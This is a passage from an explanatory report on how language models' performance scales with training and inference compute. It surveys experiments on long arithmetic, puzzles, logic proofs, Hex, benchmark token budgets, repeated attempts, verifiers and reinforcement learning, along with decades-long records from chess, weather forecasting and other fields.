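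The exponential curve is hard to reconcile with Raju and Netrapalli's finding that $p^L$ fits long repetitive tasks badly. The two groups used different kinds of addition. Raju and Netrapalli asked for the sum of two long numbers, the task on which their own formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspected that the model was switching between methods as the numbers got longer. When they told it to split each number into digits and follow one fixed procedure, its results matched the formula. Laber and colleagues compared only two versions of the exponential curve, so other curves may fit their data as well. The growth of the decay scale with model size is probably less sensitive to the choice of curve.

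### From parameters to compute

The 0.69 exponent relates list length to parameters, and converting it to training compute requires an assumption about the amount of training text. If a developer trains every model size on the same text, compute rises in proportion to parameters and the exponent stays at 0.69. But *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts that the 2022 work behind the Chinchilla scaling law found that text should grow in proportion to parameters. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so it then grows as the square of the number of parameters, and the exponent halves to about 0.35.

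Neither assumption describes these five models well. They learned to reason from R1, so part of the compute behind them went into a much larger model. Four of them were built on Alibaba's Qwen models, but the largest was built on one of Meta's Llama models, which was trained differently and divides text into tokens differently. Mixing the two families doesn't seem to have distorted the result for addition, because the smallest and largest Qwen-based models alone give an exponent of 0.68, but it may explain some of the irregularities in the other tasks.

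The conversion to inference compute is easier. Each token takes an amount of calculation roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and in these data the length of a correct answer grows as about the 0.7 power of the length of the list. A model with ten times the parameters can handle a list about 4.9 times as long and writes about three times as many tokens to do it, so it uses some 30 times the compute. The exponent for inference compute is therefore about 0.47. (This leaves out the cost of attention, which would lower it further.)

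The results cover one family of models from early 2025, tested without tools. A model that can run code can add 500 numbers with a short program, and the same program can add 500,000. The exponents describe how reliably a model works through a long calculation in its own text, which matters most for work it can't do by running code.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

When a model fails on a long task, it may have chosen the wrong steps, lacked some fact, or made a slip while carrying out steps it knew. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only slips were possible, because the model was given both the facts and the plan. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers supplied a word, and the model had to look up its value and add it to a running total.

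Sinha and colleagues first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of giving the correct total. In both families, larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gain from size did not seem to be shrinking, even though the task needs no extra knowledge and most of the models could already do it for one turn. Because each family had at most four sizes, the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law, so the experiment supports a trend but gives no returns exponent.

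Models made almost no mistakes when they only had to look up values or only had to add pairs of numbers, even over many turns. Their accuracy slipped when they had to keep a running total, and it fell fastest when they also had to look up values.

To separate the effect of a model's earlier errors from the effect of longer text, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, only the length of the text lowered accuracy, and scale largely prevented this drop. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. When the history contained wrong answers, accuracy fell as their share rose, even in the largest models. Scale doesn't seem to help here because a language model learns to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and when the text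 is full of mistakes, that is another mistake.

The accuracy of Qwen3 reasoning models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer rather than the most likely continuation, or that the models may have ignored the earlier answers, which never appeared in their written reasoning. Asking ordinary Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have the same benefit. Shortening the history a model could see did help, but this only works on tasks where the latest total is the only information needed.

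The same weakness seems to occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published records of failed agents and judged that the agent seemed to be repeating its earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These are rough estimates from reading annotations.

Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. The researchers searched for the greatest number of words whose values a model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, no model managed more than six, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was also within that limit, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Among other reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432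 and GPT-5 2,176. The developers of most of these models don't publish how much compute they used, so the eighteenfold range can't be used to calculate a return on compute.

Spending the same number of tokens in parallel helped much less. A Gemma3 model improved only slightly when it produced many short answers, using as many tokens in total as a chain of thought, and the majority answer was chosen. This agrees with the theoretical result on serial problems described earlier, though addition can in principle be done in parallel. Another variant, multiplying a chain of two-by-two matrices, is believed to be truly serial, and models that didn't write out their reasoning couldn't multiply even two matrices.

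### Puzzles with more and more pieces

The best-known experiment with problems of adjustable size had much less encouraging results. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. A simulator checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

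On the smallest puzzles, models without written reasoning matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

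Reasoning models also wrote fewer tokens as problems approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most of their token budget was still unused. This complicates measurements of returns to inference compute, because if accuracy stops rising with a larger budget, extra tokens may not help, or the model may only have stopped using them.

Measuring difficulty in disks makes the collapse look more abrupt than it is. A Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task. A model that gets one move in 200 wrong would solve six disks 73% of the time, eight disks 28% of the time and ten disks less than 1% of the time. Even if the number of moves a model could complete were proportional to its compute, ten times the compute would add only about three disks.

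A constant error rate doesn't fully explain these results, though. With eight disks, models typically made their first mistake around move 40, yet Claude could nearly always complete the 31 moves that five disks require. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. The same kind of move seems to become less reliable in longer puzzles. Zhao found a similar pattern with chains of simple sums.

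*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised several objections to these results. The most damaging was that some of the river puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs of people cannot all get across in a boat that holds three, but the original version of the study marked models wrong for failing to solve these cases. Lawsen also pointed out that the blocks puzzle asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one, which is far easier to find.

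A further objection was that models ran out of tokens, or stopped early to save them. At about 10 tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for up to 12 disks. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable percentages, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

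In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks, and argued that their conclusion still holds. Models already failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, they made their first illegal move long before reaching any length limit, often in the first tenth or so of the solution. The researchers also ran R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens, to check whether long answers failed simply because they gave random errors more chances to occur. R1 did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% before.

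The reply deals fairly well with the limit on length, since a model that makes a wrong move at step 40 has not yet reached that limit. It doesn't show that the models failed to understand the puzzle. In a later test, Raju and Netrapalli fixed the tower at ten disks, gave the models a simple rule for each move, shuffled the disk labels to rule out memorised answers, and varied only the number of moves requested. Accuracy still collapsed on long requests, but it followed the curve that their model of accumulating errors predicts. That suggests a failure of execution, as in the running totals.

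Factors other than compute also affect execution errors. When Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite multiplication as a problem about polynomials, which labels each digit's position, it outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro given an ordinary prompt.

### Deeper proofs from more training

A researcher can set the problem size in advance and measure how much training a model needs to solve problems of that size. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules about invented properties, followed by four statements, only one of which can be proved. A puzzle's depth is the number of inference steps that must be chained together to prove that statement. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, separately for each maximum depth, and counted the training steps $T$ it needed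 to answer 90% of new puzzles correctly.

The number of training steps grew as a power of depth, $T \propto D^{\gamma}$, which fitted better than exponential growth. With plain "if–then" rules, the exponent $\gamma$ was 1.05, so doubling the depth took about twice the training. The exponent rose as the researchers added "and", "not", "or" and "for all", and reached 2.60 with the full set, so doubling the depth took about six times the training. The returns exponent, $1/\gamma$, therefore fell from 0.95 to 0.38.

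The order of the training examples mattered nearly as much. With rules that included "and", raising the depth gradually during training gave a returns exponent of 0.75. Mixing all depths from the start gave 0.59, and training only on the deepest puzzles gave 0.42. Developers can thus change the exponent by improving the training schedule, while a faster chip only gives them more compute at the same exponent.

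These figures count training steps, and a step takes more compute if the model writes longer answers. Since deeper proofs probably need longer answers, the exponents for compute are likely to be somewhat lower. The models could also solve puzzles deeper than any they had trained on, but accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth.

### Hex on boards of different sizes

The earliest of these experiments, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), predates reasoning models. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. The networks trained on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a network improves by playing against itself and uses a tree search to look ahead. Hex was convenient because its rules are the same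 at every size and an existing program could play perfectly on all of these boards, so the networks could be measured against perfect play. Training took only about 500 hours on gaming graphics cards.

On each board, the best rating available for a given amount of compute followed an S-curve. It was flat at the level of random play, rose, and then levelled off at perfect play. In the rising part, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. A 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1, so a 500-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by about 18. This gives a returns exponent of 1.25, which is super-linear. Jones also gives a rule of thumb that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three, which implies an exponent of exactly 1.

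Jones notes that a very simple game has the same property. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that training in Hex may similarly give a network a number of strategies proportional to its compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later work found similar power laws for playing strength in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

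Returns are logarithmic, however, when measured by the size of the board a network can play perfectly. Each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7, so ten times the compute added a little more than one row, and going from a 3×3 board to a 9×9 board took about 118,000 times as much. The compute at which a network first began to beat random play also rose with board size. Testing only small networks on a large board would have shown no ability, but results from smaller boards accurately predicted those on larger ones. Jones found no sudden jumps that would suggest a network had discovered some key idea.

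Jones also varied how far the networks searched ahead during play on the 9×9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a network play equally well with about 15 times less search, until it was hardly searching at all. MIRI gives a similar figure for language models, about 25 times. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. On reflection, Jones's explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

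### The measured exponents

The table gives the exponents from the three experiments where one can be calculated. For parity and brackets, it uses the better-fitting version of the curve.

| Experiment | What increases | What the developer adds | Returns exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laber and colleagues, addition | Numbers in the list | Parameters | 0.69 |
| Laber and colleagues, lookup | Items in the list | Parameters | 0.52 |
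| Laber and colleagues, parity | Bits in the string | Parameters | 0.25 |
| Laber and colleagues, brackets | Brackets in the string | Parameters | 0.07 |
| Wang and colleagues, "if–then" rules | Depth of proof | Reinforcement learning steps | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, full logic | Depth of proof | Reinforcement learning steps | 0.38 |
| Jones, strength at Hex | Odds of winning | Training compute | 1 to 1.25 |
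| Jones, size of Hex board | Rows mastered | Training compute | Logarithmic: about 1.2 rows per tenfold increase |

Only the odds of winning at Hex show linear or super-linear returns. These odds are against an opponent whose compute stays fixed, and they stop rising once play is perfect. When returns are measured by problem size, every central estimate is below 1.

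## Experiments with more reinforcement learning and more time to work

Adding long lists of numbers gives clean exponents, but it isn't a typical use of language models. To test the effect of compute on more realistic work, researchers have given finished models more tokens and more attempts, or trained them with more reinforcement learning, and measured how their scores changed on tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and hacking.

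### Seven benchmarks with very large budgets

The broadest comparison is the AISI study mentioned at the start, in which McFadyen and colleagues used 12 models and seven benchmarks. They ran six models on the five main benchmarks, ten on a set of 71 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, and five on the 32-step simulated attack. Token limits ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on the simulated attack.

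In the main tests, all models used the same simple set-up, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. When a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the run if the answers became repetitive. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), while in the other it received only an acknowledgement. The hacking tests came from earlier work and always included feedback.

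Each run received the score of its best answer, even when the model had no way to identify it. The curves can therefore never fall, and they overstate the results for someone who sees only the final answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks.

The table shows the average gain beyond the largest budget that published evaluations typically use. The plus-or-minus figures show how much the gain varied between models, and the last column gives each gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

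| Benchmark | Tasks | Tokens, usual budget to limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
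| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each curve was still rising at the budget limit. They applied their cut-off of 1 point per tenfold increase to the last doubling of the budget, so a curve counted as still rising if that doubling added at least 0.3 points.

By this test, TerminalBench scores were still rising for all six models. The total gain was small because the usual budget was already close to the limit. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median task allows 15 minutes, so published runs on most tasks stop much earlier.

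All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens, and three of the five models tested on the simulated attack were still improving at 100 million. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the first 16,000 tokens. Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early on FrontierMath, while most of the later ones kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens.

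### What newer models do with the extra tokens

A newer model might score higher because it solves harder tasks, solves the same tasks more reliably, or needs fewer tokens. To separate these explanations, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solvable by a model if at least two of the model's runs solved it. They then fitted a trend across the models' release dates.

From the oldest model to the newest, the share of tasks within reach rose by about 63 points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag challenges, 25 on TerminalBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose by only 10 points on HealthBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the first three benchmarks, most of the improvement came on harder tasks. (With twelve problems, the FrontierMath figure is very rough.)

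On every benchmark except HealthBench, newer models were also more reliable on the tasks they could solve. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on capture-the-flag challenges and about half as many on HealthBench, but showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

Returns to inference compute therefore depend partly on training. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag challenges, newer models gained more points from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve any tasks. A flat curve for one model is weak evidence that the next model's curve will be flat.

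### The mathematics of repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to try again. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. While this chance is small, it is close to $kp$, so ten times the attempts gives nearly ten times the chance. It can never exceed $kp$, and the returns exponent never rises above 1, so independent attempts can't produce super-linear returns on any problem.

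Returns on a whole benchmark are usually much lower. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems a model solves at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew by a factor of 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model solved 15.9% with a single attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The gain is steep, at about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts, but the returns exponent is only 0.23.

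If every issue had been equally hard, with a 15.9% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would have solved 82% of them and 250 would have solved practically all. The actual share solved rose more slowly because the issues varied in difficulty. The model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, then kept trying issues it almost never solved.

This spread of difficulties can turn an exponential into a power law. After $k$ attempts, the model has probably solved the problems where $p$ is well above $1/k$ and failed on those where it is well below. The share still unsolved is therefore roughly the share of problems with $p$ below $1/k$. Suppose the share of problems with a success rate below $x$ is proportional to $x^a$ when $x$ is small. Then

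$$\text{share unsolved} \propto k^{-a}$$

With $a = 0.3$, making ten times as many attempts halves the number of unsolved problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the power laws in Brown and colleagues' data to a tail of very hard problems. The chance of failure falls exponentially on each problem, but the tail makes the average fall much more slowly. The exponent $a$ therefore depends on the mix of problems as well as the model, and a benchmark with fewer nearly impossible problems would show higher returns.

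Repeated attempts also change which model is worth training, since a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula combining model size, amount of training text and number of attempts to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under this formula, the optimal models are much smaller and trained on far more text than under the Chinchilla scaling law. They then trained such models, which did better than Chinchilla-style models with the same inference budget. The tests were simple enough for models this small, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to frontier models.

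When answers vary in quality instead of being right or wrong, the best of many attempts improves ever more slowly as attempts are added. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, scored sampled answers with a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) and found that the highest scores closely followed the upper tail of a bell curve. On a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5 and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2. Li, Qian and Mou got more from the same budget by trying several partial answers, estimating which was most promising and spending the remaining attempts on it.

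### Why a verifier decides whether the gain is usable

Solving a problem once in 250 attempts is of little use without a verifier, such as a unit test or a proof checker, to identify the attempt that worked. Brown and colleagues note that in coding and formal proofs, where software can check answers, extra attempts directly improve performance.

An imperfect verifier limits the gain. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also accepts a wrong one with probability $f$. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

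$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so making more attempts raises the chance that some answer is accepted without making an accepted answer more likely to be right. With a verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, an accepted answer is right 92% of the time if the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, 50% if it succeeds on 1%, and 9% if it succeeds on 0.1%. Harder problems therefore need a more accurate verifier to keep accepted answers equally reliable.

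When a learned score replaces a strict check, more attempts can lower accuracy. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, explain that choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger pool increasingly favours answers that score well only because of the scorer's errors. Majority voting needs no verifier, but with many attempts it returns the model's most common answer. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, voting is nearly always right when the wrong answers are scattered, but almost never right when one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time.

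The AISI study shows how much checking answers can help on realistic tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. On two of them, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, models can run code to test their own work, which may make outside feedback less necessary.

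The result for Humanity's Last Exam depends on an answer key, which open research questions lack. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where answers can already be checked, as with code or formal proofs. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submitted answers recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks, so a rough verifier may sometimes be enough.

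### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed their runs to compare one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. A task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On HealthBench, they counted a score of at least 0.38 as a success.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
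| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |

The first two benchmarks consist of questions that a model answers directly, so it loses little by starting over. In the other three, the model works with files or code, and a short run can end before it makes useful progress. Newer models generally benefited less from separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

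The table also shows that letting one run continue barely raised the HealthBench score, while ten runs made at least one good answer much more likely. To benefit, a user would still need a way to recognise the good answer, which may take a doctor for clinical advice.

### When longer work lowers accuracy

The AISI curves use the best answer in each run, so they can't show when a model abandons a correct answer. Scoring only the first or last answer made the largest difference on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct solution once they found it.

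McFadyen and colleagues cite two other 2025 studies in which longer runs reduced performance. Gema and colleagues called the effect "inverse scaling in test-time compute", and Laban and colleagues reported that language models get lost in conversations with many turns. In the running-total experiments described earlier, a model's own past mistakes also made further mistakes more likely.

Revision can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders, it changes a right answer to a wrong one 10% of the time and a wrong answer to a right one 20% of the time. Its accuracy then moves towards 67% from any starting point, rising on questions where it began at 40% and falling on those where it began at 80%. Reliable feedback prevents the fall because the model can stop at the first right answer.

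### Too hard, too easy and in between

Extra compute helps most on problems that a model sometimes solves. Making ten attempts adds little if each is almost sure to fail or if the first is almost sure to succeed.

Reinforcement learning depends on problem difficulty in the same way. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common method in which a model makes 16 attempts at each training problem. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The last column of the table gives the chance that a group includes both successes and failures.

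| Success rate per attempt | Success rate with ten attempts | Gain in points | Groups of 16 that teach the model something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 8.6 | 15% |
| 10% | 65% | 55 | 81% |
| 25% | 94% | 69 | 99% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50 | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 10 | 81% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 1 | 15% |

The table assumes a perfect verifier and independent attempts. Khatri and colleagues found that training reached a higher final score when they left uninformative groups out of each batch. Permanently removing problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time also helped.

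The size of each learning step also matters. In a simple case, a model chooses between only two strategies, one that works and one that doesn't, and picks the working one with probability $p$. Under the simplest form of reinforcement learning, $p$ rises at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. It rises fastest at 50% and about 640 times more slowly at 1%, which produces an S-curve with a long flat start. Easier training problems or a better starting model can shorten that start.

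### S-curves in reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to measure how far reinforcement learning can take a model. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. They fitted the average success rate $R$ after training compute $C$ with

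$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets the curve's steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

For their best recipe, $B$ was about 2, so going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about nine times the compute. For the gain over the starting score, the returns exponent is $B$ times the share of the gain still to come. It starts near 2 and stays above 1 until the model has made half of its gain, so returns are super-linear until then. The exponent for the score itself is lower, because the score doesn't start at zero. The fits also leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, when progress followed the curve less closely.

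The ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing longer answers or using larger batches of problems slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a developer who compared these options in short runs would have chosen the wrong ones. A plateau may therefore be specific to one training method, and a better method may bring further gains on the same task.

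Returns to reinforcement learning also depend on the starting model. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies both pre-training and reinforcement learning compute, and derives a scaling law for how pre-training changes the later learning curve. Returns measured on one base model may therefore understate what the same reinforcement learning compute would do for a better one.

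### Does reinforcement learning scale poorly?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning gives much lower returns than inference compute. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Each chart showed scores on a mathematics competition over a roughly hundredfold range of compute. Scores rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning.

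At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Later charts showed a similar pattern. Across o1 and its successor o3, the score rose from 26% to 88% as training increased about 10,000-fold. Moving from o1 to o3, which used about ten times the reinforcement learning, helped about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

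These gains are still steep, at roughly 16 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute and 30 per tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord's objection is mainly about cost. Early reinforcement learning was cheap because it used little compute compared with pre-training. A tenfold increase might have raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten.

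xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord guessed that a gain comparable to the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute, which is out of the question.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that inference is often the better use of extra compute for tasks a model can already do, but calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and Ord read the slopes off a few points. Epoch AI also points out that Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older method. That comparison comes from far smaller training runs than OpenAI's, so it shows that the slope can change, but not what the slope is at the frontier.

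Epoch AI also disputes that long reasoning will stay expensive. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months. Better software and cheaper chips thus make a given result cheaper, even if the returns to compute on any one model stay the same.

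The most recent measurements suggest that short training runs can't show how far the gains will continue. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted almost perfectly. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, the results for a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while those for a model trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

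### Better first attempts, fewer problems solved in many

Reinforcement learning can reduce the returns to repeated attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the most common result was that the model succeeded more often on its first attempt but solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts than it had before training. This happened especially in mathematics. A developer who compares only first attempts would miss the decline over many attempts, and one who can run a thousand attempts and has a good verifier might prefer the model from before this training.

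The reason seems to be that training makes a model favour fewer strategies. For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from the Qwen model before and after mathematics training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. If training suppresses the right strategy for a rare problem, the success rate on that problem can fall close to zero, and no realistic number of further attempts will make up for it.

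Training can also have the opposite effect. On BoxNet, a planning task that the model rarely solved, mathematics training raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In the strategy comparison, about 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Those approaches may have been new, or too rare to appear in 16 tries. Adding coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming contests, so the choice of training problems also mattered.

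### Which tasks have steep returns

In these studies, returns are steepest on tasks where a model can make partial progress, test it and use the result to decide what to do next. FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking challenges all allow this. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that chances to search, revise and check matter more than the subject. They cite a 2024 study by Sprague and colleagues, which found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems.

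A reliable check identifies the successful attempt during use and supplies the reward during training, but it doesn't guarantee that more compute will help much. SWE-Bench Pro has unit tests, tools and a working environment, yet nearly doubling the largest budget normally used on it added only 0.3 points. More than nine in ten unsolved runs ended with tokens left because the model kept submitting much the same answer. More compute helps only while the model still has different approaches to try that have a reasonable chance of working.

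Missing knowledge may explain why one long run gained so little on HealthBench, since a model without access to reference works can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. The researchers also list other possible causes, including a grading method that misses improvements and a set-up that doesn't suit the task. Seven benchmarks that differ in subject, tools, grading and usual budget are too few to separate these explanations. A cleaner test would use one set of tasks and vary only the tools or the quality of the verifier.

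## Long records from games, weather forecasting and science

Chess programmers, weather services and oil companies were buying faster computers decades before language models existed. Their records cover far larger increases in compute than most experiments do, but algorithms and data were improving at the same time.

### Five fields over several decades

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles such records for five fields. In the table, NOAA is the US weather and ocean agency. Protein folding scores come from CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes before laboratories publish them.

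| Field | Record | Measure of compute | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs from 1957 to 2019 | Positions examined per second | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | Programs since 1990 | Operations per second | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | NOAA, 1972 to 2017 | Capacity of NOAA's computers | Error 0.33 °F smaller | 94% |
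| Protein folding | Five systems, about 2015 to 2021 | Processors × speed × running time | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration | BP, about 1999 to 2020 | Capacity of BP's computers | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The compute figures vary in quality. NOAA's figure is the capacity of its whole computing system, not the compute used for each forecast. For protein folding, the researchers read around 200 papers but could extract compute figures for only five systems, and one of those figures is a rough estimate. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three for lack of reliable data.

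Within each field, every tenfold increase in compute came with roughly the same gain, so steady progress needed exponential growth in compute. NOAA's compute grew by about 50% a year, and the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F to 3.0 °F over 45 years.

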